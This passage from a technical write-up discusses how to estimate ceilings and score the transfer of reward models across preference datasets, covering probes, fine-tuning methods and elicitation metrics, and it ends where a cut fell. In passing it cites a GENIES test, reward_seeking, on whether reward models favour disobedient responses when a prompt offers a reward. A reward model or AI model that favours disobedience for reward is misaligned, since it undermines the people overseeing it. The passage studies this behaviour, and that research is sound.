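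HelpSteer3's pairs are much longer than Anthropic Helpful's, so equal numbers of pairs may contain different amounts of text. It is still better to match the number of pairs, because each pair provides one label, but the developer should check that the maximum input length does not cut off the longer examples. *HARVE*, for instance, limited its inputs to 1,024 tokens.

### Selection bias

Suppose all seven methods have a true accuracy of 90% on the target, and the developer tests each of them on 250 pairs. The standard error of each score is

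√(0.9 × 0.1 / 250) = 0.019, or 1.9 points.

If seven methods all have a true score of 90%, some will score higher and others lower by chance. If their errors are independent and roughly normally distributed, the highest of the seven scores will be on average 1.35 standard errors above the true value. Here that is about 92.6%, so a developer who reports the highest score as T will overestimate the ceiling by about 2.6 points on average.

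The errors are not independent, because the methods are scored on the same test pairs and tend to fail on the same hard ones. If the scores have a 0.5 correlation, the bias falls to about 1.8 points. Trying more settings increases the bias. Six learning rates for each of the seven methods make 42 candidates, and if their errors were independent, the best score would be about 4 points too high.

The developer can remove this bias by picking the winner on a separate selection set and measuring its accuracy on other pairs, so that luck in the selection doesn't raise the measured accuracy. The winner may not be the best method, which can make T too low, but usually only slightly, because a clearly worse method will rarely come first.

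Alderete and colleagues first searched for a better LoRA learning rate on the test split and found gains of 1.04 to 1.34 points over the default. They then calculated that picking the best rate on the test split could by itself produce a gain of 1.03 points, so they moved the search to a validation split.

Clymer and colleagues do not mention using a separate set to choose the best of their seven methods. If they chose on the test pairs, the resulting bias is probably small on most targets. LoRA beat Mass Mean Shift by 8 points on average on the targets of the hardest shifts, and a lead that large is seldom due to chance. The bias could be larger where several methods scored about the same, which may include some of the 19% of targets on which LoRA was not the best.

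### Full fine-tuning, LoRA and head-only training

Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the model, so in principle it can find any solution that LoRA can. One might therefore expect it to give the higher ceiling, and earlier comparisons mostly suggested that it does. According to Alderete and colleagues, a 2022 study by Chen and others found that reports of equal performance had often chosen checkpoints and reported results on the same set. With a separate selection set and 10 to 20 seeds, LoRA trailed full fine-tuning by 0.7 to 1.9 points on tasks with more than 1,000 training examples.

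Much of the difference between full fine-tuning and LoRA may come from the learning rate. Alderete and colleagues first used rates recommended in earlier work, and full fine-tuning scored 84.6% while LoRA scored 82.6%. They then tried six rates for each method, with five seeds per rate, and chose the best on the validation split. With the chosen rates and 15 seeds per method, full fine-tuning scored 84.1% and LoRA scored 84.4%.

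LoRA was also much more sensitive than full fine-tuning to a poorly chosen learning rate. On the validation split, its accuracy was 86% to 87% between one eighth and one half of the recommended rate, 83.6% at the recommended rate and 68.0% at five times that rate. Full fine-tuning still scored 83.2% at five times its own recommended rate. Tuning the rate reduced the standard deviation across LoRA seeds from 2.0 to 0.65 points, so a wide spread between seeds may mean the learning rate is too high.

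This evidence comes from safety classifiers with 400 million parameters, and the repeat comparison covered only one of the study's two model types. The recommended LoRA rate was 2 × 10⁻⁴, and Clymer and colleagues and Le and colleagues used the same rate for their LLaMA models. But Alderete and colleagues used a scaling factor c four times as large as the original LoRA rule would give, so the same nominal rate had a stronger effect, and the match doesn't show that the other two studies' ceilings are too low. *HARVE* used 5 × 10⁻⁶, one-fortieth of that rate. Rates for reward models vary so much that a developer can't safely copy one from another study and has to search for it on the selection set.

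Few studies directly compare fine-tuning methods on reward models. *Tiny Reward Models* (2025) trained specialist reward models for chat, reasoning and safety from two small language models with 150 and 400 million parameters. It used both full fine-tuning and DoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately. DoRA did considerably better on reasoning, so training more weights evidently did not guarantee a better reward model.

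Head-only training freezes the language model and trains only the final linear layer. It takes little compute and can teach the model little that is new, because it cannot change how the model processes text. But it can use only what can be extracted linearly from the last layer's activations, so it may miss much of the relevant information in the model.

Le and colleagues ran an experiment that gives a rough idea of the loss. They froze three Llama reward models that had learned HelpSteer3 from a weaker model's labels, then trained a linear classifier on each model's activations with the original labels. The classifiers scored between 70.2% and 75.2% on HelpSteer3, while a model tuned with LoRA on original labels scored 79.3%. The frozen models had already trained on HelpSteer3 prompts, so head-only training on the untouched base model might score even lower.

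LoRA with a well-chosen learning rate is a sensible first candidate for the ceiling model, and full fine-tuning is worth adding if the developer has the resources. Training only the head gives a useful lower estimate of the ceiling. If the head-only score is close to the LoRA score, the base model's features already contained most of the information needed to reach the LoRA score.

The layer that the head reads can also affect its score. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) trained linear classifiers on the activations of models that process both images and text. On three reward benchmarks, classifiers that read an earlier layer beat those that read the last layer at every model size. On one benchmark, full fine-tuning matched the earlier-layer classifier only in models with at least 8 billion parameters. On another, full fine-tuning fell behind the classifier at 32 billion parameters,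 although that run had stopped at step 150 of 400. The training data did not come from the benchmarks, so these are transfer scores, not ceilings, but they suggest that a low head-only score may partly reflect a poor choice of layer.

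## Probing for target knowledge instead of fine-tuning

Even a carefully trained ceiling model can make T too high if fine-tuning builds a new circuit, a group of weights that together carry out one computation. Clymer and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning built such circuits for some of their simpler puzzles.

A probe avoids this problem. It is a small classifier, usually linear, whose input is a model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it reads a text. The developer trains only the probe and freezes the network's weights, so the network cannot acquire new circuits. If the developer trains the probe on target labels, its accuracy on other target pairs is a second estimate of the ceiling, one that depends more closely on what the base model already represents.

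### A linear probe on pairs of responses

The developer first runs the untouched base model on each prompt with one of its responses and stores the activations at the last token, where the model has read the whole response. In LLaMA-30B, one layer's activations at one token form a vector of 6,656 numbers. Let h(x, a) be this vector for prompt x with the better response a, and h(x, b) the vector for the same prompt with the worse response b. The probe's input is the difference between them:

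d = h(x, a) − h(x, b).

The subtraction removes much of what the two vectors share, such as the topic of the prompt. The probe itself is a vector w of the same length, and it estimates the probability that a is better as

P(a beats b) = σ(w · d),

where w · d means multiplying the matching entries of w and d and adding up the products. Suppose the vectors had only two entries, with h(x, a) = (2, 1) and h(x, b) = (1, 3). Then d = (1, −2). With w = (3, 1), w · d is 3 − 2 = 1, and the probability is 73%.

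Training fits w with the same loss as for a reward model, usually with a penalty on large weights. The probe has no constant term, so swapping the two responses changes a predicted probability of 73% to 27%.

Since w · d equals w · h(x, a) − w · h(x, b), the probe is a reward model that computes the score r(x, y) = w · h(x, y). Fitting it on the last layer is the same as head-only training. But a probe can use any layer, so the developer fits one for each layer at each of several penalty strengths and chooses among them on the selection set.

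### Mass Mean Shift

Clymer and colleagues took a different kind of probe, Mass Mean Shift, from work by Li and others (2023) on making language models more truthful. The probe uses the outputs of attention heads, the components that move information between token positions. LLaMA-30B has 3,120 heads (52 in each of its 60 layers), and each head outputs 128 numbers per token.

The method first trains a logistic classifier on each head's output at the last token and keeps the 48 heads whose classifiers best predict the labels. For each of these heads, it averages the outputs over all the good responses and over all the bad ones, then subtracts the second average from the first. The result is a direction θₕ for head h. To judge a new pair, the method subtracts the head's output for the second response from its output for the first, which gives dₕ, and computes

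score = (1/48) Σ cos(dₕ, θₕ).

The cosine is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. If the score is positive, the method picks the first response. For a ceiling, both the choice of heads and the averages come from target training pairs.

A difference-of-means probe is much less prone to overfitting individual training pairs than a fitted probe, but it ignores how the entries of the activations vary together. Suppose one entry equals quality plus length, and another equals length alone. A fitted probe can subtract the second from the first and recover quality exactly. If length is unrelated to the label, the difference of means points along the first entry only, so length remains in the score as noise. If the better response is always 1 higher in quality and the length differences are normally distributed with a standard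 deviation of 2, the fitted probe ranks every pair correctly, while the difference of means ranks 69% correctly.

The prompt also affects performance. Linear Artificial Tomography finds a direction in whole layers instead of single heads. In GENIES, it did four points worse with a prompt that asked the model to consider how far the responder had followed the instruction than with the prompt format of Mass Mean Shift.

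Contrast-Consistent Search uses no labels. It adds a question about whether the response follows the instruction, appends "Yes" to one copy of the text and "No" to another, and searches for a direction that gives the two copies probabilities adding up to about 1. Many features other than quality can satisfy this condition. The method barely beat guessing on the GENIES targets, even though Mass Mean Shift showed that the frozen model contained much more information. A low score is therefore poor evidence that the base model lacks knowledge.

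### How a probe can miss knowledge

A linear probe can only add up weighted activations, so it misses any knowledge that requires further computation. Suppose the better response is always the one in the same language as the prompt, and the activations represent the prompt's language and the response's language as separate features. Subtracting one response's activations from the other's removes the prompt's language, because it is the same for both. The probe can then distinguish the Spanish response from the English one but can't identify which matches the prompt, so it scores 50% if half the prompts are in each language. Fine-tuning could teach the network to combine the two features. Unless some layer already represents the match directly, the probe ceiling will be far too low.

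A probe at the end of a response may also miss relevant information that is present only in the activations at earlier tokens. A base model predicts the next token, which doesn't necessarily require it to have evaluated the response by that point. Adding a question about the response to the end of the text may cause the network to combine the information there, although the result for Linear Artificial Tomography shows that this can also lower the score.

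### How a probe can learn the task itself

With 6,656 weights, a linear probe can almost always fit 650 training pairs perfectly, whatever their labels, so its training accuracy is uninformative. Testing on new pairs exposes memorisation, but a probe can also learn rules that work on new pairs and depend little on the base model's ability to distinguish good responses from bad ones. Activations contain a lot of information about which words a text uses. Given 50,000 labelled pairs, a probe could learn hundreds of rules, such as that responses with the word "unfortunately" usually lose, even if the base model had no such ability.

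Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their probes predict a word's grammatical properties, such as its part of speech, from a language model's activations. In the control task for parts of speech, each word in the vocabulary gets a random tag that stays the same wherever the word appears, and the same kind of probe learns to predict these tags. The language model cannot have learned these random tags, so a probe that predicts them well must have learned them from the training labels. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. Probes with a hidden layer did about as well as linear ones on the real task but much better on the control task, so they were less selective.

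The developer has to adapt the method for preference data. If the developer only shuffles the labels of the pairs, every probe will score about 50% on new pairs, however much it has memorised, because the new pairs' labels are random too. The random labels have to follow a rule that also applies to the test pairs. For example, the developer could assign a random number to every word that begins a response, and label the response with the higher number as better. If a probe scores 80% on the real labels and 52% on these, its selectivity is 28 points. If it scores 78% on the random labels, the 80% is weak evidence about the base model. The control score depends on which surface feature the developer picks, so it is a rough guide.

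Pimentel and others (2020) argued against the preference for simple probes in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They treat probing as a way to estimate the mutual information between the labels L and the activations H, which is how much knowing H reduces uncertainty about L:

I(L; H) = entropy(L) − entropy(L | H) ≥ entropy(L) − the probe's expected loss on new data.

Balanced binary labels have an entropy of 1 bit, so a probe with a loss of 0.6 bits shows that the activations contain at least 0.4 bits of information about each label. A better probe with a loss of 0.3 bits would raise this lower bound to 0.7 bits. On this view, a researcher should use the best probe available, however complex, because a simpler one only gives a looser bound. Pimentel and others also point out that the network computes its activations from the text, so the activations cannot contain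 more information about the label than the text does. They suggest comparing the activations with a simpler representation of the same text, such as word vectors that ignore context.

How easily a probe can extract the information also matters for a ceiling. The text of a maths problem determines the answer, so a large enough probe could in principle learn to work it out, but this would not show that the base model can. A developer therefore has good reason to keep the probe linear, report a control score, and compare the probe with a classifier trained on a simpler representation. If a classifier that uses only word counts reaches 75% and the probe reaches 77%, the base model has contributed little. Description-length tests measure ease of extraction more directly by accounting for how many labels the probe needs.

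### MRMBench and the problem of common classes

Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Preference Representations*, used probes to evaluate finished reward models. Their benchmark, MRMBench, has six tasks. The harmlessness labels come from PKU-SafeRLHF and the rest from HelpSteer, a dataset that rates each response from 0 to 4 on five qualities. Each example is a single response with a class label, rather than a pair of responses. Each task has two classes in the easy version and three in the hard version. The reward model stays frozen while a linear classifier learns to predict the class from the last layer's activations. The classifier trains for one pass over roughly 10,000 to 15,000 examples and is tested on about 1,000 per task.

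The table shows accuracies on the easy version. Some come from Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in the longer version of *Probing Preference Representations*.

| Model | Harmless | Helpful | Correct | Coherent | Complex | Verbose | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B | 90.9% | 71.1% | 72.6% | 69.9% | 91.1% | 82.2% | 79.6% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct (baseline) | 80.4% | 66.3% | 69.4% | 67.0% | 89.1% | 79.1% | 75.2% |
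| RM-Gemma-2B | 54.5% | 71.7% | 74.5% | 72.5% | 90.9% | 82.2% | 74.4% |
| OpenLLaMA-3B reward model | 54.5% | 71.7% | 74.5% | 72.7% | 91.1% | 82.2% | 74.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B (baseline) | 68.7% | 60.1% | 58.8% | 64.9% | 88.4% | 74.2% | 69.2% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that reward models capture human preferences in their activations, partly because GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B beats its baseline by 4.4 points on average. But RM-Gemma-2B and the OpenLLaMA-3B model have almost identical scores on all six tasks despite coming from different base models, probably because both probes nearly always guess the same class.

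RM-Gemma-2B's results on the hard version support this. The class of harmless responses is the same in both versions, and the model's harmlessness scores, 54.5% on the easy version and 45.5% on the hard one, add up to 100%, as they would if the probe always guessed "harmful" in one version and "harmless" in the other. Its helpfulness score is 71.7% in both versions, which fits a probe that always guesses "helpful".

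If so, constant guessing scores about 74% on average. On the five HelpSteer tasks, the better model, GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, averages 77.4% and RM-Gemma-2B averages 78.4%, so GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B's whole advantage comes from harmlessness. Its activations may still contain information about the other five qualities, because a probe that has learned something can score below constant guessing if its training set is more balanced than the test set. Plain accuracy can't show how much the probe has learned. Training on pairs avoids this problem, because a probe on the difference between two responses has no majority class to guess, so chance is always 50%.

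The harmlessness scores are more informative, since always guessing the same label scores only about 54.5%. A probe on LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct scores 80.4%, and one on the reward model built from it scores 90.9% with the same labels. Wang and colleagues describe their baselines as trained on preference data, but a table caption by Huo and colleagues describes them as untrained on such data. If the caption is right, preference training made harm much easier for a linear probe to detect. A ceiling set by probing the model before preference training would then be too low for a model that has had it.

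Wang and colleagues also trained ten reward models on between 50,000 and 400,000 preference pairs and used each to tune a language model. For every quality, probe accuracy on the hard version correlated above 0.8 with the tuned model's win rate against a fixed baseline. More preference data could have raised both probe accuracy and win rate, so this is only modest evidence that the probes measure what makes a reward model useful.

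### A probe trained on source labels

Le and colleagues used probes to examine ANCHOR, their method for training a strong model on a weaker model's labels. ANCHOR adds a penalty when the strong model's activations on the response drift from those of the pretrained model. They compared it with naive training, which has no such penalty, and with a method that rewards confident predictions. These three methods produced the frozen HelpSteer3 models covered in the discussion of head-only training. Le and colleagues trained linear probes on those models using the original labels, then tested the probes on two other datasets without further training.

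| Training | Reads the activations | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | probe | 71.07% | 55.06% | 69.33% |
| Naive | own reward head | 75.74% | 54.42% | 68.69% |
| Confidence-based | probe | 70.19% | 58.96% | 70.05% |
| Confidence-based | own reward head | 71.91% | 61.02% | 71.53% |
| ANCHOR | probe | 75.19% | 59.95% | 70.25% |
| ANCHOR | own reward head | 77.60% | 61.15% | 71.82% |

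The ANCHOR probe beat the naive probe by 4.89 points on Anthropic Helpful and by 0.92 points on UltraFeedback. The first difference is too large to be explained by which 2,332 pairs happened to be in the test set. The second could easily be noise, since each score on the 1,728 UltraFeedback pairs has a standard error of about 1.1 points.

These scores measure how well the probes transfer, not the target ceiling, because the probes never trained on target labels. The same base model reached 72.64% on Anthropic Helpful after training on that dataset. If a developer mistook the ANCHOR probe's 59.95% for the ceiling, the ANCHOR reward model, at 61.15%, would appear to have transferred perfectly.

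A probe can also fall short of the best linear readout. In all three models, the reward head, which is itself a linear readout, beat the probe on HelpSteer3 even though it was trained on the weaker model's labels. If the probes and heads read the same activations, better weights existed and probe training did not find them.

This design would give a target ceiling if the probe were trained on Anthropic Helpful labels, using the original base model. A second target probe, trained on the source-tuned model, would help to show why that model does poorly on the target. If both probes score 72% and the source-tuned model's own head scores 61%, the information survived the source tuning but the head does not use it. If the second probe instead scores only 63%, the source tuning has removed the information or made it harder to read.

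### When the probe and the fine-tuned ceiling disagree

The developer should first check whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. Both models judge the same test pairs, so the difference depends only on the pairs that exactly one of them gets right. If the probe alone is right on 40 of 1,000 pairs and the fine-tuned model alone on 60, the difference is 2 points, with a standard error of about √(40 + 60) / 1,000, or 1 point.

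The probe will usually score lower than the fine-tuned ceiling model. Suppose the source-tuned model scores 62%, the probe 74% and the ceiling model 90%. If the probe has a low control score and the target data contain no spurious cues, at least 12 points of the 28-point gap between the source-tuned and ceiling models are a failure of transfer, because the frozen base model already represented enough to reach 74%. The other 16 points may reflect knowledge that the base model had in a form the probe couldn't read, or knowledge that fine-tuning taught it. To investigate, the developer can try other layers, add a question after the response, or use a probe with one small hidden layer. If one of these reaches 88% and still does badly on the control task, the base model already had the knowledge behind most of those 16 points. If none does, the developer should report the ceiling as a range from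 74% to 90%, because the failure of a few probes doesn't prove that the knowledge was absent.

If the probe scores below even the source-tuned model, it must have missed something and cannot serve as a ceiling.

If the probe scores higher than the fine-tuned model, the first thing to check is the fine-tuning. A model with a trainable head can use any linear readout of its last layer, so it should at least match a probe on that layer. If it doesn't, a bad learning rate or overfitting could be the cause. If the best probe reads an earlier layer, the later layers may have discarded the information, and fine-tuning on a few hundred pairs may not have been enough to recover it.

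The developer should retune the fine-tuned model and check the probe for spurious cues, annotators' taste and selection bias, all of which can affect a probe even when the network is frozen. If the probe still beats the fine-tuned model on fresh pairs and its control score is low, its accuracy is the better estimate of T, because the base model already represented at least that much target knowledge before tuning.

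## Scoring transfer against the ceiling

Once the developer has T, from fine-tuning or from a probe, they can compare S with it in several ways, and the choice can make the same two accuracies look good or bad. Most of this section uses one example from Le and colleagues, the strong Llama model tuned on HelpSteer3 with the original labels. It scored 79.34% on HelpSteer3's test pairs (its source score) and 60.98% on Anthropic Helpful. The same base model scored 72.64% on Anthropic Helpful after tuning on that dataset.

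| Score | Formula | What it measures | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap, or target drop | T − S | points lost by training on the source instead of the target | 11.66 points |
| Source drop | source score − S | how much lower the model scores on the target than on its own kind of data | 18.36 points |
| Elicitation ratio | S / T | the share of the ceiling's accuracy that the source-tuned model reaches | 0.84 |
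| Chance-corrected ratio | (S − 50%) / (T − 50%) | the share of the ceiling's lead over guessing that it reaches | 0.485 |
| Differential elicitation | (S − Z) / T | what source tuning added to the untuned model, as a share of the ceiling | needs Z |

An elicitation ratio of 0.84 suggests that most of the ability transferred, while a chance-corrected ratio of 0.485 suggests that less than half did.

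### Source drop and target drop

A developer with too few target labels to train a ceiling model can still compute the source drop. It shows how much less accurate the reward model is on the new data, which may be all that someone deploying it needs to know. As a measure of generalisation it is misleading, because it also includes any difference in difficulty between the two datasets:

source drop = target drop + (source score − T)

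18.36 = 11.66 + 6.70

The last term compares two models, each tested on the dataset it was trained on. By this measure, Anthropic Helpful is 6.70 points harder than HelpSteer3, perhaps because its labels are noisier or its responses are closer in quality. A model that transferred perfectly would still show a source drop of 6.70 points.

Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, proposed this split and tested it on more than 14,000 shifts across 21 models and seven language tasks, including sentiment analysis, question answering and summarisation. For fine-tuned models, the difference in difficulty accounted for at least 75% of the variation in the source drop in five of the seven tasks. It accounted for between 2% and 60% of the variation in the target drop. They concluded that a large source drop often reflects a harder target.

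This result is partly arithmetic, since the difference in difficulty is one of the two terms in the source drop. But the difference could only dominate because the target drop varied much less. The study also found that, in the same five tasks, the rank correlation between S and T averaged between 0.68 and 0.95 across models, while the correlation between S and the source score was never above 0.31. Calderon and colleagues recommend reporting both drops, or the target drop if only one is available.

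Their study included no reward models, and most of its shifts were changes of topic within one kind of dataset, whereas preference datasets also differ in who labelled them and how. But the six helpfulness shifts for the Llama model in Le and colleagues show a similar pattern.

| Source → target | S | T | Source drop | Target drop | Elicitation ratio | Chance-corrected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
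| HelpSteer3 → Anthropic Helpful | 60.98% | 72.64% | 18.36 | 11.66 | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Anthropic Helpful → HelpSteer3 | 67.76% | 79.34% | 4.88 | 11.58 | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| UltraFeedback → Anthropic Helpful | 64.67% | 72.64% | 12.64 | 7.97 | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| UltraFeedback → HelpSteer3 | 71.26% | 79.34% | 6.05 | 8.08 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Anthropic Helpful → UltraFeedback | 71.47% | 77.31% | 1.17 | 5.84 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
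| HelpSteer3 → UltraFeedback | 73.50% | 77.31% | 5.84 | 3.81 | 0.95 | 0.86 |

Between HelpSteer3 and Anthropic Helpful, the target drop is almost the same in both directions. The source drop is nearly four times as large when the target is Anthropic Helpful as when it is HelpSteer3, because the 6.70 points add to it in the first case and subtract from it in the second. A developer who looked only at source drops would conclude that training on Anthropic Helpful generalises far better.

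The source drop and the target drop both average 8.16 points over the six shifts. The averages must match because each dataset serves equally often as source and as target, so the differences in difficulty cancel. But the source drop ranges from 1.17 to 18.36 points, while the target drop ranges from 3.81 to 11.66. With just one or two shifts, the source drop is therefore a much less reliable guide to the average.

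The source drop can be negative even when transfer is incomplete. The Qwen model tuned on Anthropic Helpful scored 71.31% on that dataset and 75.23% on UltraFeedback, a gain of 3.92 points. The ceiling on UltraFeedback was 77.43%, so tuning on Anthropic Helpful instead of UltraFeedback lost 2.20 points. Calderon and colleagues call this the "unobserved" scenario, because a developer who compares only the model's scores on the two datasets sees no loss.

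### Splitting the gap when the labels come from a weaker model

The gap is in points of accuracy, so the developer can divide it into parts that add up. Le and colleagues do this for students that learned from a weaker model's labels:

T − S(student) = [T − S(original labels)] + [S(original labels) − S(student)]

S(original labels) belongs to the strong model trained on the source's original labels, so the first bracket is the loss from changing datasets and the second is the extra loss from the weak labels. The Llama student that trained on HelpSteer3 without any special method scored 54.42% on Anthropic Helpful, so

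18.22 = 11.66 + 6.56.

On this account, about two thirds of the student's shortfall would remain even if the weak labels matched the original HelpSteer3 labels perfectly. Better training methods reduced only the other third. The student trained with ANCHOR, which limits how far the activations drift from the pretrained model's, scored 61.15%. Its gap of 11.49 points is the sum of 11.66 from the change of dataset and −0.17 from the weak labels. The negative term is too small to distinguish from zero, so ANCHOR removed roughly all of the loss from weak labels and left the transfer gap unchanged.

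The split depends on the order in which the developer makes the two changes. Le and colleagues change the dataset first and the labels second. With the opposite order, the intermediate model is a student that trained on Anthropic Helpful with a weaker model's labels, and it scored 72.60% there:

18.22 = (72.64 − 72.60) + (72.60 − 54.42) = 0.04 + 18.18.

Now almost all of the loss appears to come from the change of dataset rather than the weak labels. Both calculations are correct. They differ because some of the loss arises only when weak labels are combined with a new dataset, and each order attributes that part to a different cause. Weak labels did little harm on Anthropic Helpful, but they lowered the score by 3.60 points when the student trained and was tested on HelpSteer3, and by 6.56 points when it then had to transfer to a new dataset. The two teachers also trained on different datasets,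 so their labels may differ in quality.

To find out how much better source labels would help, a developer should use the order in Le and colleagues, because it compares two models that both trained on the source. For this student, the gain is 6.56 points. A developer deciding whether to collect target-domain prompts and label them with a weak model needs the opposite order, which gives a gain of 18.18 points.

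### The elicitation ratio and lucky guesses

Clymer and colleagues define elicitation as the share of pairs a model gets right out of those it is capable of getting right. To turn this definition into S / T, they assume that a model is capable of judging every pair it gets right. This assumption often fails when there are only two responses to choose from, because a model that is guessing still picks the better one half the time.

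In the example, random guessing would have an elicitation ratio of 50 / 72.64 = 0.69. The useful part of the scale therefore runs from 0.69 to 1, and the model's 0.84 is just below the middle of that range. The ratio for guessing also changes with the target's ceiling, from 0.50 at a ceiling of 100% to 0.83 at a ceiling of 60%. A ratio of 0.85 can therefore mean good transfer on an easy dataset with a high ceiling, but almost none on a hard dataset with a low one.

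The elicitation ratio can be badly misleading, as one result in GENIES shows. *reward_seeking* is a dataset that tests whether reward models favour disobedient responses when the prompt offers a reward, such as $100, for disobeying. After tuning on maths problems, LLaMA-30B scored 45.6% on it, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing. The ceiling was 91.9%, so the elicitation ratio is 0.50, which a reader could take to mean that half of the model's ability had transferred.

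If the developer has kept the result for each test pair, they can get closer to the original definition by taking the pairs that the ceiling model gets right and finding the share that the source-tuned model also gets right. The Anthropic Helpful test set has 2,332 pairs, of which the ceiling model gets about 1,694 right and the source-tuned model about 1,422. Suppose that exactly one of the two models is right on 700 pairs. Both are then right on (1,694 + 1,422 − 700) / 2 = 1,208 pairs, and the share is 1,208 / 1,694 = 71%, compared with 84% for the ratio of the two accuracies. Random guessing would average 50% on this measure, whatever the ceiling was.

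### Correcting for chance

The chance-corrected ratio follows from a simple model of guessing. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share k of the pairs and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy is then

k + (1 − k)/2 = ½ + k/2, so k = 2 × (accuracy − ½).

An accuracy of 60.98% gives k = 0.22, and 72.64% gives k = 0.45. Out of 1,000 pairs, the source-tuned model would know 220 and guess correctly on another 390. The ceiling model would know 453 and guess correctly on 274. The ratio of the two known shares is

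0.2196 / 0.4528 = 0.485.

The factor of 2 cancels, leaving (S − 50%) / (T − 50%). On any target, random guessing scores 0 and a model that matches the ceiling scores 1. On tests where the model picks the best of four responses, chance is 25%, so the developer would subtract 25% instead.

The correction also cancels out random label noise in preference data. If a random share e of the labels is wrong, the distances of S and T from 50% both shrink by a factor of 1 − 2e, which cancels when one distance is divided by the other. The table shows how noise changes each score when the ceiling model is right on 90% of pairs and the source-tuned model on 70%.

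| Wrong labels | T | S | Gap | Elicitation ratio | Chance-corrected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 70% | 20 points | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 82% | 66% | 16 points | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 30% | 66% | 58% | 8 points | 0.88 | 0.50 |

As the labels get worse, the gap and the elicitation ratio both make the transfer look better, even though neither model has changed. The chance-corrected ratio is better for comparing targets whose labels differ in quality, but only if the labelling errors are independent of the models' errors.

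The guessing model also fails when a model makes systematic errors, which are common in reward models. Let w be the share of pairs on which the model reliably picks the worse response, for instance because it always prefers the longer one. Its accuracy is

k + (1 − k − w)/2 = ½ + (k − w)/2.

Accuracy therefore measures only the difference between k and w. A score of 60.98% could come from a model that reliably ranks 22% of the pairs correctly and is at chance on the rest, or from one that reliably ranks 50% correctly and 28% incorrectly and is at chance on the remaining 22%. These models need different remedies, because the first has learned too little that applies to the target, while the second has learned a rule that systematically ranks some target pairs wrongly.

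When w is larger than k, accuracy falls below 50% and the known share becomes negative, so it can't be read as an amount of knowledge. GENIES has several such cases, including *crt_1*, a dataset of questions in the style of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which an intuitive answer is wrong. After tuning on visual puzzles, LLaMA-30B scored 13.2% on it, against a ceiling of 100%, so its chance-corrected ratio is −0.74. The model chose the wrong response in 87% of pairs, far more than the 50% expected from guessing, which means it distinguishes the two responses well even though it usually chooses the wrong one.

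The developer can look for systematic errors by training the source-tuned model with several seeds, say five. If the model guessed independently on a pair in each run, it would be wrong all five times in about 3% of cases (1 in 32). If 28% of the pairs are wrong in every run, most of those errors are probably systematic. However, the runs share a base model and training data, so even their guesses will tend to agree, and this percentage will somewhat overstate w.

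### Differential elicitation

Clymer and colleagues rank tuning methods by differential elicitation, (S − Z) / T, which is the tuned model's elicitation ratio minus that of the zero-shot baseline. They subtract the baseline so that tuning gets no credit for what the untuned model already gets right. The table shows six of their shifts for LLaMA-30B tuned with LoRA. The last column gives the differential elicitation of random guessing, (50% − Z) / T.

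| Source → target | S | Z | T | Elicitation ratio | Chance-corrected ratio | Differential elicitation | Coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *raven_matrices* → *sycophancy_mimicry* | 94.4% | 51.6% | 96.8% | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.44 | −0.02 |
| *math* → *personality_traits* | 65.0% | 87.2% | 100.0% | 0.65 | 0.30 | −0.22 | −0.37 |
| *code* → *truthful_qa* | 58.8% | 40.7% | 93.9% | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
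| *math* → *reward_seeking* | 45.6% | 48.3% | 91.9% | 0.50 | −0.11 | −0.03 | 0.02 |
| *code* → *wrong_arc* | 42.4% | 18.4% | 95.2% | 0.45 | −0.17 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| *raven_matrices* → *crt_1* | 13.2% | 36.8% | 100.0% | 0.13 | −0.74 | −0.24 | 0.13 |

On *personality_traits*, tuning on maths problems lowered accuracy by 22 points from the untuned model's 87.2%. Only a comparison with Z reveals this drop, because both ratios make it look as if part of the ability had transferred.

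The shift to *wrong_arc* shows the opposite problem. The instructions in this dataset call for wrong answers to science questions, so the right choice is the response with the incorrect answer. The base model assigns higher probability to correct answers, so the zero-shot baseline Z is only 18.4%. After tuning on programming problems, the model scores 42.4%, and its differential elicitation of 0.25 is the second highest in the table. Choosing at random would score 50%, which gives a differential elicitation of 0.33. When Z is far below 50%, any change that makes the model's choices more random raises its score, even if the model has learned nothing about following instructions.

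The random policy in Clymer and colleagues' results has the same advantage. On another shift to *wrong_arc*, from a mix of general instructions and exam questions, the random policy got 0.36 and LoRA got −0.09. The effect is strong enough to influence a leaderboard. Contrast-Consistent Search, which learns without labels, tied with LoRA for average differential elicitation on the benchmark, although its score was within 0.05 of the random policy's on ten of the 15 shifts.

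A developer can guard against this by comparing S with whichever is higher, Z or 50%. On *wrong_arc* the modified score is (42.4 − 50) / 95.2 = −0.08, while the scores for *sycophancy_mimicry* and *personality_traits* stay the same. The modified score no longer credits a method for removing a harmful preference, so it is worth reporting alongside the original. The rise from 18.4% to 42.4% is a real change in the model's behaviour, even though it isn't evidence that the model can judge these responses.

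Differential elicitation also has no fixed maximum. A model that matches the ceiling scores (T − Z) / T, which is 0.81 on *wrong_arc* and 0.13 on *personality_traits*. A score of 0.10 would therefore be close to the best possible on *personality_traits* but only about an eighth of the best possible on *wrong_arc*. Dividing by T − Z instead of T would give the untuned model a score of 0 and the ceiling a score of 1 on every target. But this can produce extreme scores when T − Z is small. On *personality_traits*, where T − Z is 12.8 points, the source-tuned model would score −22.2 / 12.8 = −1.73.

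### Small denominators

Research on weak-to-strong generalisation has shown what happens when such a denominator gets close to zero. Its standard score is performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

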